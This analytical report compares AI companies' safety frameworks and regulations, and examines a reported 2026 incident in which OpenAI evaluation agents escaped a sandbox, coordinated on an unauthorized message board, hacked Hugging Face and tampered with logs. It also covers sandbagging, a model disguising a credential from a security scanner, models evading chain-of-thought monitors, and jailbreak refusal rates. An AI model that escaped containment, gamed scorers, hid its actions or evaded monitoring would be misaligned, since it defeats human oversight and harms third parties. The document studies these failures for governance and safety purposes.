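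The higher threshold is therefore a defensible way to set priorities if large disasters account for most of the total. The lower one is still useful because smaller incidents happen more often and can reveal weaknesses before a larger disaster. A company could use both, provided it explained how it divides its effort between them.

### One document or two

Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary documents before OpenAI did. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The compliance framework covered cyber offense, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's description of the framework also included harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026).

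Anthropic has a third list in the law it proposed in June (Anthropic, 2026), which would cover four catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* identifies them as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development.

| Risk | EU Code's compulsory list | SB 53 | Anthropic's compliance framework | Anthropic's voluntary policy | Anthropic's proposed law |
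|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Yes |
| Automated AI research | As a source of risk | No | Not named separately | Yes | Yes |

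Anthropic says it keeps two documents so that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can focus on the catastrophic risks "we prioritize most" instead of adding every legal obligation. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms than SB 53 does, such as existential threats. OpenAI (2026) similarly explains that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law, while its governance document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

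Google DeepMind has kept a single document. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, has capability levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and combines misalignment with AI research in one further category. In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, tentatively welcomes the single document and refers to an earlier argument by GovAI researchers that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need separate ones.

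Google DeepMind's framework supports that argument because it covers all four of the EU's compulsory risks alongside the company's own concerns. Williams and Freund also note that the information in Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what companies are expected to report under SB 53 and the EU Code.

The split also affects what regulators can enforce. SB 53 requires a company to follow its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has designated the governance document as that framework. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is probably harder to enforce, although the law also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company with two documents therefore has an incentive to word the legal one cautiously and put its more ambitious promises in the other. But a company with a single document may make fewer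 promises, because it could be penalized for breaking any of them.

Having two documents also makes a company's priorities harder to work out. Anthropic's compliance framework covers manipulation and its voluntary policy covers automated research, and they use different definitions of catastrophe. Neither document shows how much effort Anthropic thinks one of these risks deserves relative to the other.

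### Does a legal list lead to real work?

SB 53 probably led to little new work at first, since Anthropic describes much of its compliance framework as an evolution of what it had done for years. The law can still stop a company from quietly dropping a risk. Williams and Freund report that in February 2026, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy. All of them remained in its compliance framework.

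Either list may reveal little about a company's work, so a risk's absence from a company's list is poor evidence that the company ignores it. Cyberattacks, for example, have no threshold of their own in Anthropic's voluntary policy, but the company still restricts high-risk cyber uses of its models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave selected partners and maintainers of critical software access to the model for defensive work.

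Manipulation is a better test of whether the law can make a company add a risk it would have left out. Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* reports that critics noted OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI included it again in the governance document about nine weeks before the EU deadline. Anthropic also added manipulation to the description of its compliance framework in the months before that deadline. SB 53 does not cover manipulation, so the EU's list is the most likely reason for both changes.

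For OpenAI, the visible result so far is mostly a definition. The EU's list seems to have achieved more on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework tracks self-improvement but not deception or evasion of oversight, while OpenAI's governance document has three tiers that cover both. OpenAI may change these tiers substantially, but outsiders can already compare them with test results.

The Code allows companies to match their scrutiny to the size of a risk, so a short entry on manipulation could still be reasonable if manipulation is less dangerous than the other risks. But OpenAI's stated reason is that the field is new, which justifies more research but doesn't show that the risk is small.

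## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: five criteria for which risks to track

The second version of OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) introduced a written test for which risks to include. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it judged that persuasion did not meet the test. Risks that pass become Tracked Categories, which OpenAI measures for each major release and prepares safeguards against. Some risks that fail become Research Categories, which OpenAI studies because they could still lead to severe harm.

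### The five criteria

A Tracked Category has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for these criteria.

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from an AI ability to severe harm. This criterion excludes vague fears, but also any danger nobody has thought of yet.

A risk counts as measurable only if it has tests that closely track the potential for harm. For instance, OpenAI's biology tests cover how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. Even a very dangerous ability fails this criterion if it has no good test.

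OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher than SB 53's and excludes most fraud and discrimination. The severity criterion overlaps so heavily with the plausibility criterion that, in practice, OpenAI has closer to four criteria than five. A risk needs a pathway to severe harm to count as plausible, and a plausible threat model to count as severe.

An outcome is net new if people could not achieve it with tools such as those available in 2021, without frontier AI. It can be new in scale, cost or who can cause it. For example, experts could already make some known pathogens, but a novice making one would be new. Read literally, this criterion excludes little, because almost any crime that AI made much cheaper would meet it.

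Finally, the harm must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy. That rules out slow harms that a society could correct, such as declining trust in the news. It may also rule out harms that people could repair but predictably won't, perhaps because repair is expensive and unpopular.

### High and Critical thresholds

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with that capability. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, so the safeguards must be in place during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

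| Tracked Category | High | Critical | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps experts create highly dangerous new threats, or completes the process without human help | Security controls, and protection against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, plus protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
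| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security controls |

OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower studies by experts. It then gives its recommendation to the CEO or the CEO's delegate, who makes the final decision and can also act without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

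*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the framework requests some evaluations but requires none. One of its arguments is that the framework is only a PDF, but that objection would apply to any voluntary policy. Its stronger argument is that the CEO can bypass the Safety Advisory Group, so even a perfect ranking of risks would not bind the company.

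### From the 2023 version to version 2

| Category in 2023 | Place in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological a Research Category |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication both Research Categories |
| Persuasion | Removed |

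In the "beta" version of December 2023, OpenAI graded each risk category as low, medium, high or critical. With its safeguards on, a model had to score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. OpenAI planned to get these scores by rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, explains that a safeguarded model will usually refuse a direct request in a test, but users can get around the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat it.

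The beta version also chose its categories differently. OpenAI looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" required for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Suppose a company can imagine three catastrophes. The first requires autonomy and hacking, the second autonomy and persuasion, and the third biological knowledge. Tracking autonomy and biological knowledge would cover all three. If the company instead followed version 2 and tracked hacking and biological knowledge but neither autonomy nor persuasion, it would have no tripwire for the second catastrophe.

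Choosing tripwires is closer to diagnosis than applying five criteria is, because it starts from what different catastrophes have in common. But OpenAI did not list its scenarios in the beta version, so outsiders could not check whether the four categories covered them.

The beta version had a separate scale for persuasion. At the low level, a model's writing was about as persuasive as a poor article. At the critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI described as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In version 2, OpenAI states that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria and that many need society-wide solutions. It handles them through rules for its models' behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

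This makes sense for campaign messages and opinion articles, whose effects are usually gradual and hard to attribute to one model. It is less convincing for a model at the beta version's critical level, which could plausibly cause severe and lasting harm. OpenAI does not explain which criterion such a model would fail. The old category also included tests for deception and social engineering. Deception now falls under the Research Category for undermining safeguards, and social engineering under the one for long-range autonomy.

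The definition of Critical changed too. In the beta version, a model that enabled anyone to create a known biological threat was Critical. Version 2 reserves Critical for new threats and for models that can carry out every step themselves, so the same model would only be High. OpenAI could continue developing it without the special safeguards for Critical models, even though far more people could cause a disaster.

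OpenAI also dropped its promise to search continually for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks it had not yet identified. Stein-Perlman approves, arguing that the promise never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it. OpenAI still reviews the Tracked Categories periodically, but it could not track a newly suspected danger without a known causal pathway.

### OpenAI's reasons for a shorter list

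OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as focusing more sharply on "the specific risks that matter most". The company set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it uses other policies for lesser harms. It was also releasing models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. A shorter list of risks makes it easier for testing to keep pace, since each category needs its own tests and threat model.

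Coggins and colleagues compared the list with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository and found that OpenAI prioritizes evaluation for risks in only three of them. OpenAI plans research on risks in three more and leaves evaluation of the other 18 optional. A policy on catastrophes should leave out most of a general catalogue, so these counts are weak evidence of whether OpenAI chose well. It matters more whether any of the omitted risks could be as bad as the ones OpenAI tracks.

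The experts in the Delphi study thought concentration of power was only slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks. It would probably fail OpenAI's measurability criterion, because whether power becomes concentrated depends on laws, markets and armies as well as on what a model can do.

### Selecting risks without ranking them

The five criteria are a pass-or-fail screen. A risk that barely passes and one that threatens millions of lives both become Tracked Categories, and OpenAI does not rank its three Tracked Categories against one another. It explicitly ranks only within categories, putting biological tests ahead of chemical ones and nuclear research ahead of radiological research based on severity.

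The safeguards differ between categories, but they don't amount to a ranking either. Self-improvement has the fewest requirements at the High level, even though OpenAI warns that a major acceleration of AI research could overwhelm its ability to identify and control new risks. The company treats High self-improvement as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need later. That explains the light requirements, but OpenAI can't use it to decide how to divide its staff between self-improvement and biology today.

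A screen can be enough if the company has the resources to deal fully with every risk that passes it. OpenAI may have thought it had those resources, since it had only three categories. A company needs to rank risks when two categories compete for the same engineers or computing power, or when a safeguard for one delays work on another.

### Grave risks that are hard to test

Whether a risk is measurable depends on the state of research as well as on the danger itself. Suppose a good test exists for a risk with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, but nobody knows how to test for another with a 1% chance of killing a million. The second has 100 times the expected deaths, but only the first can become a Tracked Category.

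OpenAI included long-range autonomy and autonomous replication in a tracked category in 2023. It moved them to its research categories in 2025 because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". That reason concerns how well the company understood the risks, and OpenAI did not argue that they had become less dangerous.

Nuclear weapons are a less clear case. OpenAI has trouble measuring the risk because it is hard to study outside classified settings, but the physical barriers facing an attacker also make the harm itself less likely. Those barriers might have justified a lower priority even if OpenAI had perfect tests. Although OpenAI moved the risk to research, it continues to build safeguards against dangerous requests about nuclear weapons.

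The best defense of the measurability criterion is that a threshold is useless without a test, because OpenAI would not know when a model had crossed it. A meaningless test might also create false confidence. These are reasons not to set a threshold, but a company can protect against a risk without one. It could apply a safeguard to every model above a certain level of general ability, or assume that a dangerous ability is present until there is good evidence that it is not.

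Measurability also depends partly on spending. If OpenAI invests little in tests for a risk, the risk remains hard to measure and stays off the tracked list. The company promises to develop better tests for its Research Categories, but it sets no deadline and commits to publishing summaries only where feasible.

### Research Categories that weaken every safeguard

| Research Category | What a model could do | OpenAI's potential response |
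|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions leading to severe harm without human direction | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests than in real use | Find a way to overcome it, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown | Make it a Tracked Category |
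| Undermining safeguards | Deceive people, collude with monitoring models or sabotage safeguards | Require safeguards that withstand this if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help create a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards could each make all three tracked risks harder to control. OpenAI recognizes this, and created the Research Categories partly for abilities that do not cause direct risks but could undermine the safeguards for tracked risks. The monitoring failure in the earlier invented example would fit that description.

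OpenAI tracks self-improvement even though it too causes harm mostly by making other risks appear faster than people can deal with them. An indirect cause can therefore pass the five criteria. OpenAI separated self-improvement from the other kinds of autonomy partly because it had distinct tests for self-improvement, so measurability may again have influenced which cause it tracked.

The cybersecurity entry contains the clearest statement that managing other risks depends on managing this one. OpenAI warns that a model that has long-range autonomy and could bypass monitoring or sandboxing (isolation that limits what a model can reach) might compromise the company's "ability to track and mitigate all other risks". This is a claim about criticality, and it affects OpenAI's requirements. Cybersecurity is the only category whose High threshold explicitly requires protection against misalignment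 during large-scale internal use. But OpenAI does not put cybersecurity first or separately track the ability to undermine safeguards.

The framework requires safeguards that withstand sabotage only after a model is found to be High, so a model could avoid them by hiding its abilities during testing. Suppose a model could score 80 on a hacking test with a threshold of 70 but deliberately scores 50. The Safety Advisory Group could conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action, and the requirement would then never apply.

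OpenAI's potential response to sandbagging could prevent this. If the company allowed for 25 points of hidden ability, the model would score 75 and count as High. But OpenAI would first have to suspect sandbagging, and the framework has no rule for how large the allowance should be. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. A developer that prioritized risks by cause would check for sandbagging before relying on any other test result.

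### Stein-Perlman's criticism of the misalignment safeguards

Stein-Perlman considers version 2 better organized than the beta version and welcomes its attention to misalignment during internal deployment. His main complaint is that only the cybersecurity category clearly triggers safeguards against such misalignment. Long-range autonomy might trigger them for the other categories, but OpenAI lists that only as a potential response, and he finds it unclear when the company will measure Research Categories at all. He tentatively wishes that internal use of a model with High self-improvement capability would also trigger these safeguards.

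He also objects to the standard of proof. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not define how much assurance is enough. For each route to harm, the company can rely on one or more of several claims, such as that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, or that people and other AI systems can catch its harmful actions. Some of the suggested evidence comes from models' behavior in tests and past use.

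Such evidence does little to rule out a model that misbehaves rarely. Suppose a model takes a catastrophic action once in every million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of catching it, but over ten million tasks in real use, at least one catastrophic action is almost certain. A model that could recognize tests would be even harder to catch. Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI lists undermining safeguards as a Research Category but does not seem to connect it to the section on misalignment, where it would matter most.

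Some thresholds are also vague. He points out that the High level for biology could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat or one that enables all of them. The High level for cybersecurity requires automation, but a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it could replace them.

These criticisms reflect a different ranking of the risks. Stein-Perlman thinks biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company keeps a model on its own servers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. That argument works better for cyberattacks than for biology, where the first serious misuse could be a pandemic that continues after the model is withdrawn. If he is right that people will notice small-scale misuse first, however, OpenAI's most detailed safeguards address the less dangerous risks.

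### The framework since 2025

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not publish a new version in time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the 2025 threshold.

OpenAI had already acknowledged that it needed something broader. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the framework would change, after an OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on another framework, which would cover the safety documentation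 that OpenAI thinks it should require before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

One of the August changes departs from the 2025 approach. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release. The requirement depends on a model's general ability, so it applies even if the model has not crossed a threshold in any Tracked Category.

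## OpenAI's incidents of 2026: did the framework rank the right risks?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but many of the safeguards in the Preparedness Framework apply only before a release or large-scale internal use.

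The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, and meant them to work separately. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

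This damage was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The incident matters more as evidence of how a more harmful one could begin. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot".

OpenAI asked two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept their answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

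In the outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and looked mostly at the week of July 7 to 13 (METR, 2026). Outsiders depend on OpenAI's own account for the months before that and for how the company had chosen what to monitor.

### What OpenAI had chosen to monitor

Before the breach, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought for signs of misbehavior. It concentrated them on internal deployments of its most capable models and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI considered these "the highest-risk workloads" because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

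The monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI's accounts differ on how much of its training the monitors covered. On August 18, OpenAI named training as a focus of the monitoring, but in its later technical report it described a focus on internal coding "rather than research workloads".

OpenAI's reasons for its ranking apply almost as well to hacking evaluations. The models were among OpenAI's most capable, had tools, and could reach a shared internal service with an internet connection. OpenAI probably ranked evaluations lower because it trusted the sandbox they ran in. But a model that is good at hacking is unusually likely to escape a sandbox. The evaluations were meant to measure that skill, so OpenAI couldn't know whether they were safe to run until it had the results.

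OpenAI had also turned off other protections on purpose. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, to estimate what an attacker could get out of it. This is a sound way to measure a dangerous ability, but it means the company regularly runs its models in their most dangerous form, and none of the framework's categories covers the tests themselves.

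OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so it was reasonable to monitor only some workloads. But monitoring a small workload adds little to the total. If hacking evaluations used 2% of the computing power that OpenAI devotes to running models (an invented figure), monitoring them would have used only another 0.4%.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that OpenAI should have been monitoring the evaluations, but weaker evidence that the July monitors would have caught the agents. The claim is about the August system, and OpenAI improved at least some of its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

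The company also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. That claim is less informative because some of those safeguards block the hacking that ExploitGym measures, whereas a monitor can watch for an escape without interfering with the test.

### Warnings in May and June

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had several before the breach.

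| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped the behavior |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, removed credentials and blocked known weaknesses, then resumed hacking evaluations on July 7 |
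| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on internal systems | Stopped the evaluation and, on July 20, linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

The July 5 response closed the weaknesses that OpenAI's own models had used to break in, which would have been sensible after an ordinary break-in. But it did not change the tendencies that had led the models to look for those weaknesses. They were back on the internet by July 8, one day after the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not yet understand why the agents' communication with one another mattered.

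OpenAI also acknowledges that such behavior does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. These categories may therefore have affected its response as well as its planning. Staff who saw an agent scanning a network could file it as a security problem and fix the network, while a team responsible for misaligned models might have wanted to stop the run.

### A long-running model that had already escaped

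On July 20, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a report on a different model. This general-purpose model could work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

In one internal evaluation, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The task's public instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way around the sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then posted its work publicly. In another case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not block it, and said openly that it was doing so.

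OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that checked whole sequences of actions. The monitor was important because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something no one would have approved. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low severity.

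By July 20, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, so OpenAI had probably learned most of these lessons before July 8, including that a model could escape during an evaluation. It applied them to the model that had escaped but did not extend similar monitoring to the hacking evaluations, where an escape was at least as likely and would probably do more damage.

### Other misbehavior that OpenAI disclosed

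OpenAI's technical report covers misbehavior beyond the July attack on Hugging Face. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research workload found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. In July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios, they could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

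The models also sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The models described the attempts openly in their chains of thought, and none of the tampering that OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Even so, this finding is more central to the framework than the previous one because the attempts resemble behavior that OpenAI had listed under undermining safeguards, one of its Research Categories.

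These cases make it hard to treat the Hugging Face breach as a freak event. Axios also reports that, in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. The OpenAI cases can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI runs an enormous number of agents and was searching its records much harder after the breach.

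### Astra and the rule to halt development

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. The announcement came after OpenAI's evaluation agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*.

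OpenAI's written rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but it halted only part of the work. On August 7, it paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and required monitoring of all the model's work as an agent. On August 18, it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

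The pause was still a real sacrifice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the framework's requirements. OpenAI was less clear about how much the breach contributed. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, but its published posts named both the breach and Astra as reasons.

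OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, because it had introduced the stricter controls by the time it confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical. A complete halt would also have stopped work on making Astra safer, because researchers cannot test a model's safeguards without running the model. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first.

The case against is that the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, so OpenAI had no reason to delay protection until it had confirmation. More importantly, OpenAI had not published a Critical standard before it needed one. It designed the controls, decided that they were enough and resumed development within a few weeks. The controls may well have been good, but outsiders had no earlier standard to check them against, and a company that sets its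 standard that late can choose one that its existing controls already meet.

### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, designated Astra Critical on September 1, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The release came 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI justified it by saying that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the same undefined standard that Stein-Perlman criticized in 2025.

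OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: people could misuse it, or it could take unauthorized actions itself. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, however, an attacker who made eight would still have about an even chance of getting at least one through. Attackers would also face automatic filters and closer checks on suspicious accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

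OpenAI built a test for unauthorized actions based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and set up decoy systems that they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test targeted the right behavior, but the result mainly shows that OpenAI had dealt with a failure it already knew about. The company had written in July that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior.

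OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and it stresses that most of the concerning results came from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring.

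After the breach, OpenAI expanded chain-of-thought monitoring more visibly than any other safeguard, and it thinks this monitoring would have given it a day's warning. The monitoring now works less well on a model with greater hacking ability. OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection and monitoring as a second layer. It would need that second layer most if alignment failed in a way the tests had missed, so a decline in monitorability should probably rank above a similar decline in any single protection against misuse.

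### Did the framework miss the cause?

Most of the causes that OpenAI found afterward are not on its list of tracked risks. OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to four habits: cheating for rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. A test of hacking ability might not reveal any of these. Training had encouraged some of them. During one of the runs that produced the prototype, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment and sometimes received rewards for tasks they had completed that way.

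The tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved were especially important. They were 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym but 93% of those that the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If OpenAI had looked for causes earlier, it might have rewarded agents for stopping when a task seemed broken, as it now does. Removing the unsolved tasks would have been worse, because Astra later solved some of the hardest ones honestly.

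OpenAI's thresholds also describe what a single model can do, whereas the agents attacked as a group. OpenAI did not specify in its framework whether a result that hundreds of agents achieve together should count toward one model's rating. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only as High, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as having attacked well-defended systems without human direction, which is close to the wording of the Critical threshold.

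OpenAI itself partly accepts this criticism. In August it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

Even so, more of the evidence suggests that OpenAI had identified the danger but did not act on it widely enough. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its control over every other risk. It had also listed an attempt to escape a container, a form of sandbox, as evidence that a model was not aligned. By July 8 it had seen such attempts from the long-running model and from the agents in May and June. OpenAI already understood the risk well enough to add monitors to the hacking evaluations or to stop the June run.

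The framework described the right danger, but it made that failure easier by requiring safeguards too late. OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High hacking ability, and testing a prototype is not obviously a deployment. Stein-Perlman had objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the other categories lacked this requirement, but the breach exposed a gap in the hacking category too.

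### Was it an ordinary security lapse?

The breach can also look like a familiar security failure. The agents used flaws unknown to the software's developers, and on-call staff looked at an alert and let the run continue. Both could happen at a company with an excellent list of AI risks. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the incident response. The blog post *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* calls the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", as well as a failure of alignment and infrastructure.

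This explains much of what happened, particularly the weeks between the first warnings and the breach. No ranking of risks would have revealed the unknown flaws in the software. But researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Unlike an outside attacker, a company's own models already run inside its systems. The company also gives them tools and may reward them in training for getting around obstacles. Fixing each weakness after the models find it does not change their access, tools or training.

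Priorities also affect ordinary security decisions, such as which systems to monitor and when to interrupt useful work. Since the breach, OpenAI has told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule puts containing a possible escape ahead of finishing an evaluation. On June 27, the on-call staff had already seen the agents' message board but let the evaluation continue.

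## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: thresholds derived from paths to harm

OpenAI chose its tracked risks by testing candidates against five criteria. According to the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, instead identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow one. That set becomes a Critical Capability Level, the framework's main kind of threshold. Version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, is the latest of the four versions Google DeepMind lists.

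Suppose an attacker on one path to harm must complete five steps and can manage three without help. The minimal set then includes only the abilities needed for the other two. A model that does the three easy steps very well but cannot do the hard ones has not reached the level, however high its average score. If another path has only one hard step, ability at that step alone should be enough to reach the level.

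| Critical Capability Level | What a model at this level does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Level 2+ |
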